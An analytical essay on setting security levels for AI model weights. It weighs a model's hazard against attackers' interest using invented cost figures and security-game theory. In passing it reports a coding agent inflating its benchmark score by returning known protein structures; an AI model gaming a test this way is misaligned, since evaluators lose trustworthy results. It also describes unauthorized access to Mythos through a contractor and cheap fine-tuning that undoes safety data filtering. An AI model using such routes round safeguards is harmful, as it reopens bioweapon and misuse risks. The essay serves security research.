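A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking who would benefit from the weights instead of who is planning to steal them. It knows what its model can do and roughly which states and companies have nothing comparable. However, this estimate relies on the same capability tests that developers use to judge hazard. It also doesn't show how a government ranks its targets, which is what separates OC4 from OC5.

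Interest can also change faster than security. A new open model may remove most of the gain from theft overnight, and a new ability may create it just as quickly. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data, Faisal reports. Any state that collects encrypted messages now has a strong reason to want those discoveries, and perhaps the models that could reproduce them. Restricting a model can also increase interest in stealing it, since foreign customers who lose legal access lose their best alternative to theft. A developer that waits for interest to appear before building protection will be late, because resisting sophisticated attackers takes significant investment over the longer term, as Toner says, citing RAND's study.

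### Whether warnings attract thieves

A developer that calls its model dangerous also tells potential thieves that the model is powerful. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to about 40 organisations. Members of a private Discord group said they gained access the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). They got in through a contractor's systems and used the model without taking its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident affected its own systems.

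The timing suggests that the announcement played a part, but there are other explanations. *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* (Hill) describes the group as part of a community that tracks and experiments with unreleased models, so it might have tried to get in even without a warning about danger. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. It also quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Lindner guessed that China had already got in too, but the only reason he gave was that China could do it if a Discord group could.

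In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* describes officials as privately anxious about a model that they cannot get and that the United States could use against them. A government with this fear might try to steal the model to learn what it can do, or it might spend the money on fixing its own systems. Neither article reports an attempted theft.

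We can't use these events to separate the effect of Anthropic's warning from the effect of the model's abilities, because both became public at the same time. Still, the objection applies to any rule that requires a model's security level to be public, including one based on hazard. Every intelligence agency could see from public SL5 labels which models developers consider most dangerous. Regulators could keep the labels confidential, but then outsiders couldn't check whether a developer was following the rule.

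### Whose gain should count

The most basic disagreement about an interest-based rule is over its purpose, because a theft that benefits the thief does not necessarily harm the public. If a struggling company steals a competitor's video generator and sells a cheaper version, it harms the owner, but customers may pay less. Laws on theft and trade secrets already protect the owner, so a safety regulator has little reason to demand extra security.

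Supporters can answer that the public loses when some attackers gain. Just Security argues that the case for US government action against distillation rests on keeping frontier abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. On this view, the government has its own interest in stopping distillation, whatever the companies lose. The same reasoning would justify high security for weights that a hostile army wants, but only because of what the army would do with them. An estimate of how much it would pay or how many hackers it would assign doesn't establish what that use would be.

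## Models for which hazard and attacker interest differ

A rule based only on hazard and a rule based only on attacker interest often lead to the same security level, but they disagree on some models. The table below compares the two rules for eight kinds of model. The levels under the hazard rule assume that SL2 is enough if a theft would add some fraud or abuse, and that SL4 or SL5 is needed if a theft could add mass deaths. The levels under the interest rule are those that would stop the strongest attacker likely to try to steal the model. All the levels are rough judgements.

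| Model | Hazard rule | Interest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leading video generator | SL2 | SL3 |
| Trading model | SL1 or SL2 | SL3 |
| Driving model | SL2, or SL3 if many cars use it | SL3, or SL4 if a state helps a rival carmaker |
| University model of a dangerous virus, trained on unpublished data | SL4 or SL5 | SL1 or SL2 |
| Model that can automate AI research | SL5 | SL5 |
| Old model that open ones have matched | SL1 | SL1 |
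| Unfinished checkpoint of a frontier model | Depends on a forecast | SL4 or SL5 |
| Chip-design model that would help a rival state catch up | SL2, or at least SL4 if catching up counts as harm | SL4 or SL5 |

### Valuable models that could do little harm

OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, which accompanied the company's first video generator, lists misuse of people's likenesses and misleading or explicit video as possible new risks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes restrictions on uploading videos and realistic pictures of people, and strict moderation of content involving minors. These controls would not apply to someone who stole the weights. Even so, the levels are about SL2 under a hazard rule and SL3 under an interest rule, the same as for the hypothetical company that sold video clips.

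The hazard could rise if people find other uses for video generators. OpenAI describes Sora as a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world. Such a model might help train robots, including military ones, and tests for fake or explicit video wouldn't measure how much it helps.

The gap between the rules is wider for a trading firm's price-prediction model. A rival with the weights could make the same trades, or predict the owner's, and earn a great deal before anyone noticed. Most of that profit would come from the owner and other traders, so the public would lose little. Some hazard remains, because a thief could use the model to manipulate a market, or several firms running the same model could all sell at once. An interest rule would still require SL3, while a hazard rule might require little more than SL1.

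Someone could study a stolen copy of a driving model to find situations in which it makes mistakes. Every car running that model would make the same mistakes, so the hazard grows with the number of these cars on the road, even if the model never changes. Tests of the model's abilities would miss this hazard. A rival carmaker would also want the weights, and its government might help it get them.

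### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, then predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. Most have little potential for misuse. But suppose a university group trains one on its own unpublished experiments, which show how mutations change a dangerous virus. The model could help vaccine researchers, but also someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. It earns no money, so competitors and ordinary criminals have no reason to steal it. The model might need SL1 or SL2 security under a rule based on attacker interest, but SL4 or SL5 under one based on hazard.

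The few people who might want such a model could be very capable. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lowering the skill an attack requires. The most likely thief would then be a trained scientist or a state weapons programme. If one state programme wanted the model, the interest rule would raise the required level to SL4, but the university would probably never find out about the programme's interest.

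Universities build most publicly documented biological AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About 23% of them have public weights, and 46% have public training data. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguards; the figure is 95% for the frontier language models in the database and 1.4% for all the others.

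Missing safeguards matter little for a harmless model, so a rating of the models' dangers is more informative. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier study of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look. Bengio and colleagues, who appear to report the same results as percentages, add that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. A hazard rule would require no weight security for those eight. Some developers do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use its protein-design model AlphaProteo. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that developers often choose openness by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

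The same article explains that biological models can't refuse a request, because they have no representation of what the user intends. Developers can instead leave dangerous data out of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this on ESM-2, a family of protein models that many other developers build on. They trained versions of different sizes with and without viral proteins, and scored the models' predictions about mutations by their rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest version to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral proteins in the training data and by 0.071 without them. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

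For about $80 of computing, further training on the missing proteins restored the performance that the filter had removed, even in the largest version of the model. Scale AI, working with several universities and safety organisations, also found that common techniques could recover harmful knowledge from Evo 2, an open model trained on filtered DNA data. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about proteins, which are a long way from a working weapon, and most of the filter's effect came from one family of viruses. Still, a developer can't safely treat a filtered model as harmless if the thief might have the missing data.

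Someone with a model's training data might not need its weights. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, could rebuild three biological tools. Each agent got the original training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The best agent matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules and beat ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design tool, on the main score. Each attempt cost about $13 for the molecule-design tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

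No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. One agent scored highly on it by returning known protein structures. The scores also cover only selected functions, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that the agents remembered some published material. Even so, the results suggest that guarding the weights of a simple tool achieves little once its paper and data are public. The university's virus model is different because its data is unpublished, so the university would have to guard the data as carefully as the weights.

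In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose deciding who may use such models mostly by hazard. They define four risk levels and would allow fully open release only at the lowest. Their example of the highest level is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments. Even at that level, a verified user with a specific project could receive the weights. Each recipient would hold another copy that could be stolen, so the model would be only as secure as its least careful recipient. Carter and Butchello suggest hosting the most dangerous models on protected systems that prevent downloading.

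They also warn that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain simple checks of users' email addresses and affiliations. A university laboratory that struggles with these checks is very unlikely to reach SL4 by itself. A regulator that identified risky models by their training compute could also easily overlook the laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology-specific training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs, and GovAI doubts that compute reliably indicates the risk of biological tools.

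### A model that can automate AI research

A model that could do most of an AI researcher's work would rank near the top on both hazard and attacker interest. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model of this kind would be especially worth stealing, and adds that if the developer had trained it on internal documents, a thief could extract the company's research secrets by questioning it. Those secrets could be worth more than the model because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a better training method can improve several generations of the thief's own models.

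A stolen model that is good at AI research would cause harm less directly than a dangerous virus. Google sets capability thresholds for AI research because this ability could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". A thief could use the model to develop others that are better at hacking or biology, or that nobody can reliably control. This would take a large number of chips, so the model would be much more dangerous if a state or a big company had it than if a criminal gang did.

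Both rules would probably call for SL5, though perhaps at different times. To judge whether a model has reached these thresholds, Google may look at how much the model speeds up the company's own research. Google considers this reasonable because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. A foreign intelligence agency can't see those internal results, so it might want a model because of rumours, long before the model is dangerous, or overlook one that is already dangerous.

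### Old models that open ones have matched

Once open models have matched an old closed model, stealing the closed one would add almost no harm and gain the thief almost nothing. SL1 would be enough under both rules, although the owner might still prefer a higher level. However, it is difficult to establish that open models have caught up.

Minimal security for an old model's weights is justified only if open models match that model in every ability that could do serious harm. Informal comparisons can make this look easy to show, but an average score can't establish it. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a blog post, describes a comparison in which a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a laboratory technique. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, as did Kimi K3 at a lower effort setting. The comparison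 used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence about biology in general and no evidence about hacking.

### Unfinished checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Nobody knows exactly what a checkpoint can do until someone tests it, and thorough tests often come late. Google does its main assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it runs lighter checks after each round of further training to see whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

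If a hazard rule depended on test results, an untested checkpoint would have only the protection the developer already used. A state with enough chips could finish the training itself, so it might want a promising checkpoint nearly as much as the final model, even before the checkpoint was tested. The interest rule would then call for SL4 or SL5 from early in training.

A model's safeguards may also be unfinished. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer biological filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. When SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, but some of those safeguards run outside the model and wouldn't come with stolen weights. A thief who took the early variant would have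 had fewer refusals to remove. This probably makes little difference to a skilled thief, who could remove them anyway, but it could matter if the weights leaked to people with less expertise.

Shah and colleagues propose forecasting, which would let a developer protect a checkpoint at the level the finished model will probably need. Google allows for something like this by applying safeguards before a model reaches a threshold "where appropriate", and by setting earlier alert thresholds. The drawback is that strict security would begin while engineers still need frequent access to the weights. If the forecast proved too pessimistic, the developer would have slowed its own training unnecessarily.

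### Whether hazard and interest converge

The largest differences so far between hazard and attacker interest involve specialised models. For general-purpose models, the two arguably rise together, because customers pay for the same abilities that can do harm. A model that finds flaws in a client's software can also find them in a hospital's, and one that plans experiments for a drug company could plan them for a weapons programme. If hazard and interest do rise together, ranking frontier models by either would give nearly the same order, and developers could use whichever was easier to measure.

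The coding-agent experiment supports this view, because the agents that rebuilt biological tools were general-purpose models relying on programming skills that companies pay for. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. It warns that they may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools or help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. Thiergart expects control over who uses a model to matter more as models become able to replace human workers, which is also when they would be worth most to employers.

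Different attackers value different things. Fraudsters would be eager to have a cheap model that could hold a convincing phone call in 40 languages, while a spy agency with its own linguists might ignore it. The agency might most want a model that speeds up AI research, which a gang without chips couldn't use. A single ranking by interest would have to combine these preferences, and the result might not resemble a ranking by hazard.

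A small part of what a model can do may also account for most of its hazard. The protein filter reduced performance on viruses and left other performance almost unchanged, and Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results in language models. They also describe a training method that can produce two models at once, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. A hazard rule would give the first model a higher security level than the second. A competitor wanting a good general-purpose model would be about equally interested in both.

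This exception is stronger for theft by a criminal who can only use the model as it is than for theft by a state, which is more likely to have the data and skills to restore the missing ability.

Hazard and commercial value can also grow at different rates. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as its new flagship, but SecureBio found no distinct improvement in its biological abilities. A company could improve a model's programming or writing over several generations, making it more attractive to thieves, while its usefulness to someone making a bioweapon hardly changed.

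The convergence claim is most convincing for frontier models that a state might steal, since a state has uses for a wide range of abilities. Even for these models, the claim covers only which ones need more protection than others. Two rules can produce the same ranking and still differ on whether a given model needs SL3 or SL5.

### Whether a rival state's gain is a public harm

Suppose a company trains a model to design computer chips, and tests find no dangerous ability in biology, hacking or manipulation. A state that can't buy the best foreign chips might make stealing the model a top priority, so an interest rule could require SL5. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk for further development and release, although other considerations may still justify stricter security. A hazard rule would require more than SL2 only if the rival state's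 progress counted as a harm to the public.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger to US interests is the theft of internal models, partly because China could use them to strengthen its military. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat the theft of research ideas as a national security matter, since a rival could use the stolen ideas to make up for a shortage of chips.

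*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets as the top priority. The paper also recommends public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. This makes sense if a theft harms the public beyond the company's own loss, though that harm could be greater danger as well as a smaller lead in AI. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

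Company frameworks mostly omit economic rivalry. A framework text posted by METR (2025) defines systemic risks as foreseeable, large-scale harms to people's health and safety, "public security", basic rights or society as a whole. Its main categories are hacking, weapons capable of mass harm, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Google's thresholds cover much the same risks. Neither document argues that a rival's progress is harmless, and "public security" might include the loss of a military lead. But neither gives developers a test for the harm a rival's progress could cause.

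People who want to exclude economic gains can argue that the rival country's citizens are members of the public too. If the stolen model leads to cheaper phones in both countries, it's hard to name anyone the theft harmed except the owner and perhaps the owner's employees. A rule that protects one country's lead also couldn't serve as an international standard, because the other country would count the same theft as a benefit. Supporters of the broader view can reply that governments answer to their own citizens, and that economic and military strength are difficult to separate because better chips for data centres also help weapons research.

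Open release is a useful test of the broader view. Publishing the chip-design model would help the rival state at least as much as a theft would, so a government that counts the rival's catching up as a harm should worry about publication too. It could still allow the release if it thought the benefits at home were larger, but a secret theft would bring no such benefits. If the government didn't object to the rival's progress from publication, it would need a different reason to demand SL5 to prevent theft.

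Counting all of the rival's gain as hazard would also remove most of the difference between the two rules when the thief is a state, because the model's hazard would rise with the state's gain. A narrower approach would count only particular uses of the stolen model, such as improving weapons or surveillance. Officials could then demand strong security for the chip-design model, but they would have to explain which weapons it would improve and how much sooner the rival would have them.

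## Combining the two in one estimate of expected harm

Neither hazard nor attacker interest has to set the security level alone. The public suffers from a theft only if someone tries to steal the model, gets the weights and then does harm with them. A developer can estimate these three things for each attacker, multiply them, and add up the results:

expected harm = sum over attackers of P(tries) × P(succeeds at that level) × harm if that attacker succeeds

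P(tries) is the probability that an attacker makes an attempt in a given year, and it rises with the attacker's interest. P(succeeds at that level) is the probability that the attempt defeats the model's security. It also depends on interest, because a state that badly wants the model may mount an OC5 operation instead of an OC4 one. The last term is the model's hazard, estimated separately for each attacker.

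The formula estimates the expected harm at each security level. The best level is the one with the lowest sum of expected harm and security cost.

### Three invented models

Suppose there are only two kinds of attacker, criminals (including terrorists) and states, and each kind makes at most one attempt a year. The numbers below are invented, and all sums of money are in millions of dollars a year.

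| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a criminal attempt succeeds | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a state attempt succeeds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Extra cost over the level below | – | 50 | 500 |

| Model | Chance of an attempt (criminals / states) | Harm if it succeeds (criminals / states) | Expected harm at SL2 / SL3 / SL4 | Level that public harm justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
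| Video generator | 0.5 / 0.4 | 20 / 10 | 6.2 / 2.5 / 0.5 | SL2 |
| Biological model | 0.02 / 0.05 | 50,000 / 2,000 | 380 / 100 / 20 | SL3 |
| Research-automating model | 0.5 / 0.9 | 5,000 / 20,000 | 15,150 / 9,125 / 1,825 | SL4 |

For the biological model at SL2, criminals account for 0.02 × 0.3 × 50,000 = 300 of the expected harm, and states for 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 80. Moving to SL3 reduces the total from 380 to 100, which is worth the extra cost of 50. SL4 would prevent another 80 in expected harm but cost another 500, so the developer should stop at SL3.

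SL3 would reduce the expected harm from the video generator by only 3.7, far less than SL3 costs. For the research-automating model, SL4 reduces expected harm by 7,300 more than SL3. SL4 still leaves an expected harm of 1,825, so SL5 could be worth paying for too.

This ranking differs from the one either rule would give alone. A rule based on interest would put the video generator above the biological model, because states are eight times as likely to try to steal it and criminals are 25 times as likely. A rule based on hazard would put the biological model first, because the worst theft of it would do harm estimated at 50,000. The formula puts the research-automating model first because states are almost certain to try to steal it and have a good chance of succeeding. The biological model still gets SL3, even though attempts on it are rare.

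The example assumes that a state would do much less damage with the biological model than terrorists would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower. But a state could steal the weights and then let them leak, which is also an objection to company policies that plan only for weaker thieves. Suppose a leak would add 50,000 to the harm. SL4 costs 500 and already prevents 40 of harm from criminals, so it must prevent at least 460 of harm from states to be justified. Because it lowers the yearly chance of a state theft from 2.5% to 0.5%, the expected harm from such a theft would have to be at least 23,000. A state theft does 2,000 of harm without a leak, so the expected harm reaches 23,000 when the chance of a leak after a theft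 is 0.42 (2,000 + 0.42 × 50,000 = 23,000).

None of these figures includes the owner's loss. If a theft of the video generator would cost its developer 1,000, the developer can expect to lose 470 a year at SL2 and 225 at SL3. The saving of 245 easily covers the cost of SL3. SL4 would save the developer another 180, which is not enough. The developer should therefore choose SL3 for its own sake, although a regulator concerned with public harm would have no reason to demand it. (Adding up the attackers counts the loss twice in a year when both succeed. Without the double counting, SL3 saves about 202 and is still the best choice.)

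### Thieves who choose among targets

A thief who can steal only one model will compare them, so the chance of an attempt on one model depends on how well the others are protected. The estimate so far has left this out. Researchers often study such choices as Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a defence and the attacker responds after observing it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two working systems based on these games. One plans checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the other assigns air marshals to flights.

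Suppose a thief can make only one attempt to steal one of two models, and the attempt succeeds unless security stops it. Model A is worth 10 to the thief, and its theft would do 1 unit of harm to the public. Model B is worth 2 to the thief, and its theft would do 20 units of harm. If neither model is protected, the thief takes A and the public suffers 1 unit of harm.

Protecting A helps at first. When its security stops 80% of attempts, the public's expected loss is down to 0.2, but an attempt on A is now worth 2 to the thief, the same as an attempt on B. If A's security improves any further, the thief goes after B instead, and the public's expected loss rises to 20, a hundred times what it was.

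Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found the same effect in a model where the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. Their defender sometimes prefers to leave a target vulnerable even when making it safer would be free. Bier (2005), summarising the work in a draft report of the same title, says a target can be "too secure".

It is usually better to protect B as well. If A's security stops 90% of attempts, B's has to stop more than half to keep the thief interested in A. Suppose a defender has 100 percentage points of stopping power to divide between the two. If all of it goes to A, the thief steals B and the loss is 20. If all of it goes to B, the thief steals A and the loss is 1. With about 83 points on A and 17 on B, the thief finds them equally attractive. If the defender then moves a very small amount of protection from A to B, the thief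 tries A, and the expected loss is about 0.17.

Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved a general version of this result for a defender with limited resources. The defender does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. This favours using attacker interest to divide up protection, because the attacker's values determine almost the whole split and public harm matters only for breaking the tie.

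However, the defender has to know those values accurately. If model B is really worth 4 to the thief, the thief targets B under the 83–17 split and the expected loss is almost 17. In Bier and colleagues' model, where the defender is uncertain, a target that matters more to the defender generally gets more protection. A developer with only a vague idea of what thieves want therefore has reason to consider hazard too.

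Displacement also matters less when the thief is a state that can take both models. Bier limits the attacker to one attack, supposing that it exhausts the attacker's resources or leads to capture, which fits a small gang better than an intelligence agency. RAND estimates that the leading cyber-capable states carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

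A state that can steal both A and B will go after B however well A is protected, as long as each attempt is worth making, so protecting A does not divert the state to B. Since B accounts for 20 of the possible loss of 21, each percentage point added to the chance of stopping a theft prevents 20 times as much harm at B as at A. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example of the same reversal, with two targets and one guard. The guard should protect the target the attacker prefers if the attacker can strike only once, but the target where it prevents the greater loss if the attacker can strike both.

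Hazard is therefore a better guide to protecting models against the standard operations of a capable state. Displacement could still matter for OC5 operations, which are rare enough that a state may have to choose which models to attack.

An attacker can also choose to attack neither model. Bier represents this with an opportunity cost, which can include the money spent on the attack, the risk of retaliation and the value of attacking someone else. If the thief's opportunity cost is 1, stopping more than 90% of attempts on A and more than half of those on B deters the thief. If the opportunity cost is above 2, the thief would never attack B, and the developer can protect A as much as it likes.

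Raising an attacker's opportunity cost doesn't always reduce the need for security, though. Bier finds that when this cost is low, raising it can make extra security more worthwhile, because deterrence becomes feasible. When it is already high, attacks are rare and the extra security would probably go unused.

Bier shows that as the number of similar targets grows, protecting any one of them eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone will try to steal one of 1,000 biological models, and that all are equally likely targets. Even a model whose theft would do 50,000 in harm then has an expected harm of at most 5, too little to justify SL3 at 50. To justify SL3, the chance of an attempt on that model would have to be higher, for example because thieves can also tell which models are dangerous. Developers of frontier models can justify SL3 more easily,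 since there are few such models and everyone knows roughly which they are.

In the basic version of this theory, the defender benefits from making its defences public, because it can steer the attacker towards less harmful targets. Bier assumes that the attacker already knows how much each target matters to the defender, and says that secrecy or even deception may help when an attacker could learn this from the defences. A public SL5 label could reveal how much a model matters and so attract spies, so the theory doesn't settle whether regulators should publish security levels.

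### Private and public loss

If different companies own A and B, each benefits from driving thieves to the other. Bier finds that separate owners can get into a "security race", spending more in total than a single defender would, because each counts a diverted attack as a success. But AI developers also have a reason to spend too little, since they may bear only part of the harm from a theft.

A standard way to study this is the Gordon–Loeb model, named after the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe it as a trade-off between spending on security and the expected loss from a breach. In its simplest form, an owner chooses the spending z that minimises

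z + p(z) × L

where p(z) is the chance of a theft after spending z, and L is the owner's loss if it happens. Each extra dollar usually reduces the chance of theft by less than the one before. The owner keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose the chance of theft is 0.4 / (1 + z/10), where z is spending on security, again in millions of dollars a year. The chance starts at 40%, halves with the first 10 of spending, and falls more slowly after that. An owner that would lose 900 from a theft minimises its own costs by spending 50, which leaves a 6.7% chance of theft. If the theft would also cost the public 2,700, the total loss is 3,600, and spending 110 minimises the combined costs and lowers the chance to 3.3%. If the owner spends only 50, the combined costs are 60 a year higher.

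*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms deciding whether to use capable AI. It writes the total damage from a breach as (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the loss to outsiders for each dollar the firm loses, which is 3 in the example above. The paper shows that when outsiders bear part of the loss, the best level of deployment for society is no higher than the level the firm would choose, and may be lower. The gap between private and public loss can therefore affect which models a firm uses as well as how carefully it guards them.

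The gap differs greatly between models. The video generator's owner would lose 1,000 from a theft, while the public would lose 20 at most. The owner therefore has nearly all the incentive it needs, and may spend too much if it is also trying to divert thieves to a competitor. A university with a dangerous virus model may lose almost nothing when someone copies the weights, and if it considers only its own loss, it will spend almost nothing on protecting them. Owners underspend most on models with high hazard and little commercial value, which a rule based on attacker interest is also likely to miss.

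Liability could narrow the gap by making the owner pay for harm to others. But *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, points out that some harms might exceed what developers could pay. Suppose the biological model's developer would be liable for any harm but has only 2,000 to lose. A terrorist theft would then cost the developer 2,000 instead of 50,000. SL3 would save it 40 a year but cost 50, so the developer stays at SL2 although the public needs SL3.

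The Gordon–Loeb model in this form also leaves out the attacker's reaction to better security. Majumdar and Chavan include it in their model, which deals with attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. The defender can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, or to repair the system faster after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to fund both, only one, or neither. Faster repair can be valuable even if it doesn't make a successful attack less likely, because the attacker has less time to benefit from the attack.

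This last option is of little use against the theft of weights, because a developer can't repair or recall a stolen copy. Improving security afterwards may protect the next model, but nearly all the security spending on the current model has to go into preventing theft. Majumdar and Chavan also note that the investment needed to discourage an attack can differ from the one a defender finds best. Even a developer that counted all the harm to the public might therefore accept that some attackers will keep trying.

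### Numbers the formula needs

The formula closely resembles one that the US Department of Homeland Security has used for terrorism, in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that this is generally an appropriate way to break down a risk and organise information about it. However, apart from the department's work on natural disasters, the review found none of its methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had shown that they were valid and reliable. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, also identified problems that can lead people who use such methods to spend money in the wrong places.

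There is hardly any record from which to estimate how often attackers try to steal model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025. That count apparently excludes the break-in at NovelAI and leaks by people the developer had trusted with a copy. A developer also can't conclude much from never having noticed a theft, because most of the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

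RAND's feasibility scores don't measure the chance of success that this estimate needs. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, so the scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed against SL3 or SL4. RAND also counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. And because the scores already include the attacker's willingness to proceed, multiplying them by P(tries) would count part of the attacker's interest twice.

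RAND's experts also disagreed most about OC4 and OC5 attackers, so their estimates are least reliable for the attackers who contribute most to expected harm. In the invented example, states account for 14,400 of the 15,150 in expected harm from the research-automating model at SL2.

Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average harm can give the wrong answer, even when both averages are accurate, if the two rise and fall together. Suppose an unfinished model has a 50% chance of becoming able to automate AI research. If it does, a state has a 90% chance of trying to steal it, and the theft would do the public 4,000 in harm. If it doesn't, the chance of an attempt is 10% and a theft would do no harm. The average chance of an attempt is 50% and the average harm is 2,000, which multiply to 1,000. But the state is most likely to try in the case where the theft does harm, so the correct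 figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4,000 = 1,800. With the state success rates used earlier, SL4 prevents 40% of this, a benefit of 720, which is more than its cost of 500. Using the averages would give a benefit of only 400, which is less than the cost.

A single change in technology can also affect both interest and hazard. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing used for training and use 100 times more to run each model. Stealing the weights would still save a thief the cost of training, but that saving would be small compared with the cost of running the model at scale. Fewer attackers would want the weights, and those who got them could do less with them. A thief who needed only a few answers would be much less affected.

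A developer can partly deal with uncertainty by checking how far an estimate could be wrong before the best security level changes. For the biological model, if everything else stays the same, SL3 remains the best choice for any yearly chance of a criminal attempt between 0.16% and 23%, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 5%. By the same test, SL3 remains the best choice if the harm from a criminal theft is between $4 billion and $575 billion.

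That range is wide, but the harm from an engineered pandemic could fall outside it. If one in ten such thefts led to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the average harm per theft would be $1 trillion and the model would need SL4. If only one in a thousand did, the average would be $10 billion and SL3 would be enough. Nobody has a record of such thefts from which to estimate the actual rate.

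## How biosecurity, nuclear security and federal information security choose

US biosecurity officials reserve the strictest protection for pathogens that rate highly on both hazard and risk of misuse. Nuclear authorities define a material's attractiveness as its usefulness for a weapon, so they treat attacker interest as part of hazard. US federal agencies start from the harm a disclosure would do, then add protection for information that adversaries value.

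### Accidents and thefts in biology

Laboratories classify the same germs twice, once for the risk of accidents and once for the risk of theft. For accidents, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts human pathogens into four risk groups. The title of the NIH list, as reproduced in Berkeley Lab's safety manual, says the classification is "on the Basis of Hazard". Group 1 contains organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, and group 4 contains those likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't treat. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* lists the main factors that determine the group, including how severe the disease is, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect someone. The risk group is the starting point for choosing one of four biosafety levels, which specify protective equipment, ventilation and working practices.

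Preventing accidents doesn't require estimating who wants the germ, but the US select agent rules deal with theft and misuse. Select agents are germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, and laboratories must register to hold them. At first, the rules required the same security for all of them. Rivera argued in *A Bioterror Risk-Assessment Methodology* that laboratories should instead base security on the probability and consequences of someone stealing a germ and using it as a weapon.

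The government later moved in this direction. In *Executive Order 13546*, Obama (2010) told officials to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) implemented the tier for human pathogens. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must meet physical security standards, assess people before giving them access, and monitor them afterwards.

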